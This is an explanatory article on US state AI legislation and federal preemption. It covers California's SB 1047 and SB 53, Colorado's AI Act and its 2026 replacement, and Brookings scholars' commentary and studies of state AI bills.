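# Brookings scholars on state AI laws, California's SB 1047 and federal preemption

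## State AI laws, federal preemption and the Brookings authors

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence, but its states have many AI laws. Most cover particular uses, such as hiring software or faked images, and a few cover the most powerful models. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and President Trump have tried to override those laws. Since 2024, scholars writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have counted AI bills in all fifty states and defended a California safety bill against claims they considered false. Several of them oppose federal attempts to stop the states from legislating.

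### Why the states moved first

Gridlock in Congress is the usual explanation for why states have led on AI law, and it accounts for much of the shift. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Congress that stayed mostly stuck through the Biden years while the states took the lead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts more than a hundred state laws since 2019 that create safeguards against AI threats.

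The federal government meanwhile relied on older statutes. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), a statement to a House subcommittee, lists the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act among them. A lender that turns people away because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Those statutes did not cover fake nude pictures, and Congress did not make it a federal crime to share them without consent until the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025.

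The states also needed no new authority. The Constitution reserves to them the powers it does not assign to the federal government, and they already routinely handled consumer protection. Some of their actions on AI relied only on existing law. A state attorney general, the chief legal officer who enforces a state's consumer protection and civil rights laws, can apply those laws to AI. Turner Lee and Josie Stewart, in Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), cite a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health care company over allegedly deceptive claims about its generative AI. In Massachusetts, according to Turner Lee, a student loan company agreed to a $2.5 million settlement in 2025 after the state alleged that it had done too little about the risk that its automated underwriting would harm Black, Hispanic and noncitizen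 students.

After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, legislators began filing hundreds of AI bills. Turner Lee and Stewart put the total for 2024 at nearly 700, and the Brennan Center counted more than 1,000 in the 2025 sessions. In *How different states are approaching AI*, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) found only 260 measures by June 27, 2025, of which 22 had passed. Some of the gap arises because trackers define AI bills differently. The number passed matters more, because the number introduced is a poor measure of how much law a company has to obey.

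Turner Lee also testified that states stepped in because the Trump administration had tried to slow the work of the agencies that protect consumers. That may explain why states kept passing AI laws in 2025, but it cannot explain why they started. Utah enacted its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024 and Colorado its AI Act in May 2024, both under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order had encouraged testing AI systems before release.

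### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal law prevails over a state law that contradicts it. Courts recognise three forms of preemption.

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* gives as an example the moratorium, the 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years.
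- Field preemption: federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that courts infer there is no room for the states. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona penalty for breaking federal registration rules for foreign nationals, because Congress had occupied that field.
- Conflict preemption: nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In 2011 the Court held that patients could not sue makers of generic drugs under state law over weak warnings, since federal rules obliged those makers to copy the brand-name label.

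All three kinds of preemption require a federal law, and Congress has passed little on AI. The legislation it has passed does not necessarily displace state law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no preemption clause, as Turner Lee and Stewart point out. It gives victims no right to sue, but some state laws do, and the federal act does not expressly take that right away.

Congress can preempt some state AI laws by statute, but a president generally cannot do so alone, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, on a draft of Trump's executive order on these laws. The final order relies on lawsuits against the states and on conditions attached to federal grants, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the landscape and limitations of the federal push to override state* (2026), thought it far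 from certain that the effort would succeed. Members of Congress have kept trying to pass a preemption statute. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Supporters of preemption complain mainly about a "patchwork" of differing state laws that one company must obey at once. How valid this complaint is depends a good deal on which state laws are in question.

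### Laws on uses and laws on models

Most state AI laws govern how people use AI systems. The main duties usually fall on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system on or for other people, such as an employer, lender, hospital or campaign. New York City's 2021 hiring law, an early local example, requires audits of AI screening tools and requires employers to notify applicants and let them ask for another process. A Montana law requires a person in a responsible position to review certain decisions that state and local governments make with AI. More than half the states have passed laws on deepfakes, which are realistic faked images, video or audio. Turner Lee and Stewart call deepfake laws the more popular measures.

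Colorado's 2024 AI Act belongs with these laws, though it also put duties on developers, the companies that build AI systems. The act covered systems that played a part in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs or loans. It never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the narrower law that replaced it.

A much smaller set of laws governs how companies build and release frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models trained with about as much computing power as anyone has used, and each statute sets its own threshold. California's legislature passed the first prominent bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53. In Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Malihe Alikhani and Aidan Kane call it the country's first enforceable framework for the most advanced AI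 systems. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that requires large developers to disclose risks and submit to independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

Under these statutes, a developer's duties depend on the scale of the model, and in some cases the size of the company, and they apply before any employer or lender uses the product. Legislators were concerned about weapons that kill many people or attacks on a power grid, whereas hiring laws are meant to stop software from unfairly screening out applicants.

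People on both sides of the preemption debate tend to group laws on AI models and laws on AI uses together as "state AI laws", which is misleading. A bank that lends in thirty states could in principle face thirty sets of rules on automated decisions, while a frontier developer faces laws on models in only a few states. Evidence that hiring rules are expensive for small firms has almost no bearing on SB 53, which doesn't apply to small firms. Joshua Turner and Turner Lee acknowledged in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) that one of the honest disagreements over SB 1047 was whether the law should regulate models at all or only their uses.

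### Brookings and its authors

Brookings is more than a hundred years old and describes its research as nonpartisan. Two of its centres produced most of its work on state AI law. Turner Lee directs the Center for Technology Innovation, which is part of the Governance Studies program and keeps a tracker of state AI bills. Alikhani and Kane wrote on SB 53 for the Center on Regulation and Markets. Four academics, Gregory Dawson, Kevin Desouza, James Denford and Marc Barda Picavet, used the tracker for a series of studies. Most of them work in university departments of business or management.

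The main pieces, in order of date, are these:

- September 27, 2024, commentary: Turner and Turner Lee, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, on SB 1047.
- May 14, 2025, commentary: Turner Lee and Stewart, *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress*.
- August 18, 2025, commentary: Dawson and colleagues, *How different states are approaching AI*, the first of the bill studies.
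- September 17, 2025, testimony: Turner Lee's statement to a House Oversight subcommittee, which Brookings introduces on its site under the title *Shaping the future of AI through responsible innovation*.
- December 2025 or later, commentary: Alikhani and Kane, *What is California's AI safety law?*, on SB 53. The text refers to the executive order of that December.
- January 14, 2026, research: Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, on which states introduce AI bills.
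- March 17, 2026, research: Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, on which bills pass, stall or fail.

In an earlier article, dated September 13, 2024, Chiraag Bains discusses a legal doctrine described in the title as key to preventing AI discrimination. Turner Lee cites the article in her testimony, along with the Massachusetts settlement.

Brookings files only the last two studies in the list under "research". Both set out a method and apply it to data. The commentaries are shorter, explain a law or argue a case, and are best weighed as arguments. The authors also differ in seniority. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that keeps copies of the bylines, lists Turner as a former project assistant at the center, and its copy of the May 2025 page lists Stewart as a senior research and communications assistant. Turner Lee, the most senior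 of these authors, told the House subcommittee that the testimony was "in my individual capacity".

None of this is a Brookings position, because the institution does not take one. A notice at the foot of its articles states that "each Brookings publication represents the sole views of its author(s)". It also mentions "a diverse array of funders" without naming any. Alikhani and Kane's article has a fuller disclosure, which credits one person with research and three with editorial help. These statements do not show whether AI companies give money to Brookings.

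Articles in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, carry the line "Published by The Lawfare Institute in Cooperation With Brookings". The line describes an arrangement between two publishers and does not make the articles Brookings commentary. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, urged Congress to get serious about preemption and called the thousandth state or federal AI bill of the year a troubling milestone. Their Lawfare article came out on May 9, five days before Turner Lee and Stewart warned on Brookings' own site against a ten-year ban. Crediting both articles to Brookings would make it appear to have argued both sides within a week. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article that carries the same line, treats SB 53 as a possible blueprint for a national framework.

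### Timeline, May 2024 to December 2026

- May 2024: Colorado's governor signs the Colorado AI Act.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- May 2025: The House Energy and Commerce Committee puts the moratorium into the budget bill.
- June 2025: Newsom's working group on frontier models issues its final report, the basis for SB 53 according to a California Assembly analysis.
- June 12, 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models.
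- July 1, 2025: The Senate strikes the moratorium, by 99 votes to 1 according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- November 17, 2025: Reports emerge that House Republican leaders may use the annual defense bill for preemption, according to a report critical of preemption from the Center for American Progress, a think tank.
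- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- April 2026: The AI company xAI sues over Colorado's 2024 act, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado repeals and replaces the act, by the date in LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan present their draft for a three-year preemption.
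- July 2026: News outlets report that Governor JB Pritzker has signed the Illinois AI safety law.
- October 26, 2026: Date set for the Colorado attorney general's hearing on rules under the replacement law, according to Mills.
- November 29, 2026: The privacy group EPIC is still contesting federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
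- December 2026: Colorado's replacement law and California's rules on automated decisions are weeks from their start date of January 1, 2027, which Zweifel-Keegan gives for both.

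## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require companies that train the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Legislators rewrote the bill several times before passing it, so whether a critic misrepresented it often depends on which version the critic had read.

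### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

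Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A lab that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations spends $200 million and falls under the bill. A startup that downloads the model and spends $2 million on fine-tuning it has no duties. A university team that trains its own small model with 10^23 operations, for $100,000, has none either. If the startup later fine-tunes the lab's model with 4 × 10^25 operations, for $40 million, it becomes a developer. If the price of computing then fell by four fifths, the same fine-tuning would cost $8 million and would no longer make the startup a developer. But the lab's next model would also fall outside the bill, at $40 million for the same 2 × 10^26 operations, even if it were just as dangerous.

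Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full one on request.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees who took their concerns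 to the attorney general. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

### The four alleged misrepresentations

In a Brookings article published two days before the veto, Turner and Turner Lee accused opponents of misrepresenting four parts of the bill.

The first was the level of proof. Critics said developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. Turner and Turner Lee reply that the bill at that point required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The June text, which a California Assembly committee printed with its analysis, supports their account. In August legislators changed the phrase to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires the precautions a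 reasonable person would take.

The complaint was better founded in the spring. The March version required developers to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, was criticizing an early text when it complained in April about having to guard against "every conceivable harm". That text counted dangers that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. Another early provision exempted safe models, but developers had to judge a model safe before training it. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the provision.

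The correction is sound on the second point, perjury. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. The summer version of the bill did require a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, and Wiener (2024) told Y Combinator in a July 1 letter that a wrong prediction made in good faith is not perjury.

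Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, had a better objection, which Turner and Turner Lee do not discuss. The firm largely accepted Wiener's account of perjury but pointed out that officers would be swearing to matters of judgement, such as the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. Wiener's August 15 amendments dropped the perjury clause. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on false documents replaced it.

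The third dispute was over the "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The June text defined a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a downloaded copy seemed to be exempt. But the second item was not limited to models the developer controlled, and Andreessen Horowitz read it as applying to every covered model, whoever controlled it.

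Wiener had written that the June amendment made the limit "crystal clear". Turner and Turner Lee call the case ambiguous, which seems right, since legislators later added "controlled by a developer" to the second item as well. Turner and Turner Lee are less accurate about the earlier versions, which they say unambiguously required developer control. The version in print in early June also covered copies on machines held by anyone who ran a computing cluster.

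Turner and Turner Lee acknowledge that even the final bill would have made some open releases legally riskier for developers, because a jury might find that a developer who published a dangerous model without restrictions had failed to take reasonable care. They say a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

The last alleged misrepresentation was about who would have to comply. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, publicised Li's argument that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. The bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. Turner and Turner Lee are right about small firms and academics, but Andreessen Horowitz noted that several startups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million.

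Turner and Turner Lee are less fair to the firm on fine-tuning. The firm wrote on August 2 that the bill covered fine-tuning whatever the training cost, and they treat this as a misreading. But the bill had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning until the amendments of August 15 set one at $10 million. The lack of a dollar minimum made little practical difference, because fine-tuning also had to meet a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $30 million at the price in the example above. The firm was wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Turner and Turner Lee write that only developers of very large models had compliance duties, but cloud companies had them too.

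### How much the bill added to existing law

Turner and Turner Lee also argue that SB 1047 created few new burdens. AI developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, so in their view the bill largely clarified what that care involves. Wiener made a similar argument to the investors. The argument is awkward for the bill's supporters because, to the extent that SB 1047 restated an existing duty, it gave the public little new protection.

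The argument holds for the bill's standard of care but for little else in it. A negligence suit generally requires an injury, while SB 1047 required a protocol before training began, annual audits and prompt incident reports whether or not anyone had been hurt. Ordinary negligence law doesn't impose these procedures, which accounted for most of the protection and cost the bill added. Andreessen Horowitz added that existing liability is narrower than Wiener implied, because contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That limit matters less for the disasters the bill addressed, since most of the victims would have no contract with the developer.

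The bill also let the attorney general seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. In August legislators limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk. Anthropic, a frontier lab, had asked for a change of this kind.

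Turner and Turner Lee believe that an amendment significantly weakened the bill by preventing the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before harm was imminent. They have a point about deterrence, since a company that skipped its tests would have paid no penalty for it if no harm resulted or was imminent. But they overstate the limit, because the final text did not require imminent harm for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Injunctions would still have been hard to get because, as Calvin notes, California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

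### The opponents' case and the veto

Opponents had a serious case that did not depend on any of the four claims. Representative Zoe Lofgren set out much of it in an August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the bill based liability on a science that barely existed, because there were not yet standardised tests that could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She also saw little evidence of mass casualties, despite ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Lofgren also worried that large companies would stop releasing the advanced open models that small companies rely on if they feared liability for other people's misuse.

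That last argument still applies despite the $100 million threshold, because a startup with no duties under the bill could lose the model its product depends on. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments, because they cannot track what other people do to their code.

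The argument that the science is too immature is weaker than it looks, because reasonable care does not require developers to use tests that don't exist yet. Under the final text, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Lofgren also wrote that companies would have to adhere to voluntary guidance, but the bill only required them to consider it. In a separate letter to the Assembly's speaker, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress made the more practical point that the way to prevent AI-assisted weapons is to use federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make them.

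Newsom (2024) gave different reasons for the veto, mainly that the bill used the cost and size of a model to decide what to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, yet applied stringent standards to the most basic functions of a large one. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

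None of the four corrections addresses this objection, so Newsom could have accepted them all and still vetoed the bill for the reasons in his veto message. Turner and Turner Lee do not try to settle whether the law should regulate models or their uses.

Wiener had said the threshold spared models that testing had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. Whether a developer could release a larger model then depended on its risk, not its size. This answers Newsom's complaint about basic functions fairly well, because the bill's duties concerned only catastrophic harm, but it does not answer his complaint about small models. The state agency could have lowered the number of operations in the threshold, but a specialised biology model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the bill as long as the $100 million floor remained.

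Fortune (2024) reported that after the veto, Newsom proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new guardrails. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### SB 53 and regulation by disclosure

SB 53 relies on disclosure rather than commands like those in SB 1047. California Assembly staff described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a very light touch. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and must update it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments. They must also give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns and may not retaliate against those who do.

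| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or, for some causes, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
| Ability to shut the model down | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
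| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban; the developer publishes its risk assessment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

For the lab with the $200 million model, the maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis.

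Alikhani and Kane, in their Brookings article, approve of this approach. They argue that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules, and that compulsory disclosure will produce the evidence for better ones without halting the technology's development. They admit that much of the law makes mandatory what the big companies already claimed to do, which is partly why Anthropic endorsed the bill. Voluntary commitments were weak because a company could quietly abandon a safety promise when a competitor pulled ahead, and the law no longer allows this.

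The Brookings scholars overstate what SB 53 does when they write that it turns debates about catastrophic risk into a duty of care. SB 1047 contained such a duty, but they also write that SB 53 avoids direct constraints on how companies develop models.

Alikhani and Kane's clearest mistake is their claim that no current model reaches 10^26 operations and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. In June 2024 the California Assembly committee put the leading models at roughly a tenth of the threshold, or one order of magnitude below it. Two months later Andreessen Horowitz, citing data from the research group Epoch AI, counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations and gave a growth rate of 4.1 times a year. At that rate, going from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 takes about ten months. The largest models had therefore very probably crossed the threshold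 by the time Alikhani and Kane were writing, in December 2025 or later. A gap of three orders of magnitude would put current models at 10^23 operations, a level that more than 40 models had passed by 2023, according to the same data.

The claim that no model had reached the threshold is also hard to reconcile with their own estimate that five to eight companies fall under the law, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If it were true, those companies would have no frontier model to report on, unless they had larger ones still in training. The estimate is more believable than the claim, which would lead readers to conclude that SB 53 regulates nothing yet.

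The Brookings scholars call SB 53 narrower than the European Union's AI Act but stronger on openness, because companies must publish their safety frameworks. They also welcome a provision under which California will accept compliance with comparable federal standards, but their example is the EU act, which is not US federal law. They describe New York's RAISE Act as much tougher on enforcement, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those figures are from the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor had acted on it.

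Alikhani and Kane end by asking whether the transparency reports will contain real information or drift into boilerplate, and whether regulators can keep up with models that change every month. They also ask whether whistleblowers will come forward with anything useful and whether Congress will override the law. The worry about boilerplate is similar to what Andreessen Horowitz predicted for SB 1047's certificates, and SB 53 depends on its documents far more than SB 1047 did.

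SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its first year is nearly over. Alikhani and Kane praise the law's design but cite no report or incident filed under it. Outsiders will find some of the results hard to judge. Companies must publish their frameworks and their reports on new models, but they send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the California Assembly analysis.

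## The Colorado AI Act and the Brookings studies of state bills

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act in four weeks, while California was still amending SB 1047. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, gives the dates as April 10 to May 8, 2024. A year later, Dawson and colleagues found that most of the 2025 bills on high-risk AI followed the act's model.

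### One rejected applicant under the 2024 act

Suppose Ana, who lives in Colorado, applies for a job at a company with 400 employees. Screening software from an outside vendor gives her application a low score, and the company rejects her. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the software would have been a high-risk AI system because it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Any AI-generated score or recommendation used as a basis for the decision counted as a substantial factor, so the company could not have avoided the act's requirements by having a manager sign the rejection.

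As the developer, the vendor had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also had to give the company documents on the training data, the software's limitations and the tests for bias. If the vendor learned that the software had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

As the deployer, the company owed the same reasonable care. It had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and check annually that the software was not discriminating. If the company met all its duties under the act, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

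Ana would have received a notice before the decision and an explanation after it. The explanation had to give the main reasons for her rejection, how much the software contributed to it, and what data the software used and where that data came from. She could correct wrong data and appeal, and a person had to review the appeal if technically feasible.

Ana could not sue under the act, because the Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce it. The company had a defence if it had found the violation through its own testing or review, had fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. Dawson and colleagues summarise the duties correctly but leave out who could enforce them, which makes the act sound more useful to someone like Ana than it was.

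### Bains on disparate impact

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it relied on other laws to determine which impacts were unlawful. Chiraag Bains explains those laws in the Brookings article *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group and the organisation cannot justify it.

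Courts usually decide disparate impact claims in three steps. Ana first shows that the software passes, for example, 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The company then has to show that the score serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will do the job well. Even then, Ana wins if she can show that a different test would meet the same need with a smaller gap.

Bains argues that this doctrine suits AI because few companies want biased software and developers of large models cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers. This makes intent hard to prove, but anyone with the results can compare outcomes across groups.

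One of the article's examples suggests that intent is less of an obstacle than this implies. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that had learned from ten years of applications to mark down résumés mentioning women's colleges or women's sports teams. Bains counts this as intentional discrimination because the tool classified people by sex, even though Amazon did not expect it to. The doctrine matters more in cases like the hospital algorithm that used past health care costs to measure illness. The algorithm did not expressly rely on race, but it underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients.

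Federal law already allows disparate impact claims over jobs, housing and lending, so Ana could bring one without any AI law. A patient often could not, because no federal disparate impact statute covers health care as a whole. Bains also points out that the Supreme Court upheld such claims in housing by only 5 votes to 4, and that enforcement depends on which party holds the White House. Bains asks Congress to ban disparate impact in all AI decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities, let individuals sue, give enforcement agencies more money and, ideally, require deployers to test their systems.

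Bains does not mention Colorado's act, which was then four months old. The act did part of what Bains asks for, since it covered health care and education and required assessments. But it did not give individuals the right to sue, which Bains considers essential because agencies cannot pursue every violation. Bains answers the objection about cost by saying that companies in industries such as lending spend a fraction of their money on testing, but gives no figures. Lenders are also larger than many of the businesses Colorado wanted to regulate.

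The warning about changes of government soon proved right. In April 2025, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to repeal their disparate impact regulations, and the Justice Department did so without taking public comment. The order could not repeal the statutes. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, agree with Bains that current doctrine is poorly equipped for AI. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, reports a risk that Bains does not discuss. Some people fear the doctrine has become constitutionally suspect, in which case a new federal statute might not survive either.

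### From the 2024 act to its replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado Enacts First Risk-Based AI Regulation Law* (2024) quotes his signing statement, in which he called the act a "complex compliance regime" and worried that a patchwork of similar state laws could hold back innovation. He asked for a federal law to preempt them, a request that opponents of state AI laws could cite.

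Businesses complained about the act's breadth, its cost to companies adopting AI, and uncertainty over how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The complaint about breadth was fair. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noted that the act applied to companies of any size, unlike most state privacy laws. The complaint about cost was weaker for small firms. A company using an AI system could skip the risk programme and the impact assessment if it had fewer than 50 employees, did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on the developer's assessment. It still had to give people affected by its decisions a notice, reasons and an appeal.

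Colorado postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 after xAI sued. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that followed a bipartisan committee's recommendations (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

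The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Ana's position changes as follows.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developer and deployer | None in this law; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Yearly impact assessment | Compulsory for most deployers | Not compulsory |
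| Notice before the decision | Given directly to Ana where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Main reasons, the software's contribution, data used | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; details of the data on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation first | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
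| Right to sue under the law | No | No |

The replacement is better for Ana in a few ways. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and may not simply defer to its output. If she sues under Colorado's older discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the vendor and the company. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself, provided the company used the software as the vendor intended.

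But the new law does not require anyone to look for discrimination, while the old law required the company to review that risk every year. Ana cannot learn from an explanation of her rejection that the software passes twice as many men as women, because that takes data on all the applicants. The legislature also set aside only $46,190 for the state's Department of Law to implement the new law in its first budget year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one employee's time. That supports Bains's argument that agencies cannot do all the enforcement.

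The replacement applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The old act's repeal takes effect the same day. The old duties therefore formally began on June 30, 2026, but the court order and Weiser's promise left them without practical effect.

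Weiser's office published draft rules in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), responding for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Weiser had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this does not bind the office later. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

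### The three Brookings studies

Dawson and colleagues name four states with bills closely modelled on Colorado's act. By the summer of 2025, the bills in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland had died in committee, and the Illinois bill was still in committee.

Their August 2025 study sorted the 260 measures in the Brookings tracker. Democrats had introduced 173 of them and Republicans 84, and three were bipartisan. The largest group, with 53 bills, dealt with sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and none had become law. Employment bills had the highest success rate, with 6 of 13 signed, but the study does not name them. New York introduced the most bills, while Texas passed the most.

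In January 2026, Denford and colleagues studied 385 bills to see which kinds of state introduce AI legislation. They found high activity in younger states that lean Democratic and in richer states with Democratic governors. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions. Activity was low in Republican-leaning states, in older and poorer states, and in older states with Republican governors. The researchers conclude that the two barriers are a lack of capacity and an ideological dislike of regulation.

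They are inconsistent about how the barriers work. They write at one point that either capacity or motivation is enough for a state to act, but in the conclusion they write that a state needs both. Their results fit the second version better, since both descriptions of active states combine a Democratic leaning or governor with youth or wealth. The evidence on ideology is also indirect, because the study measures party rather than beliefs about regulation. It also counts bills introduced, so it is little help in understanding a state like Texas that passes many of them.

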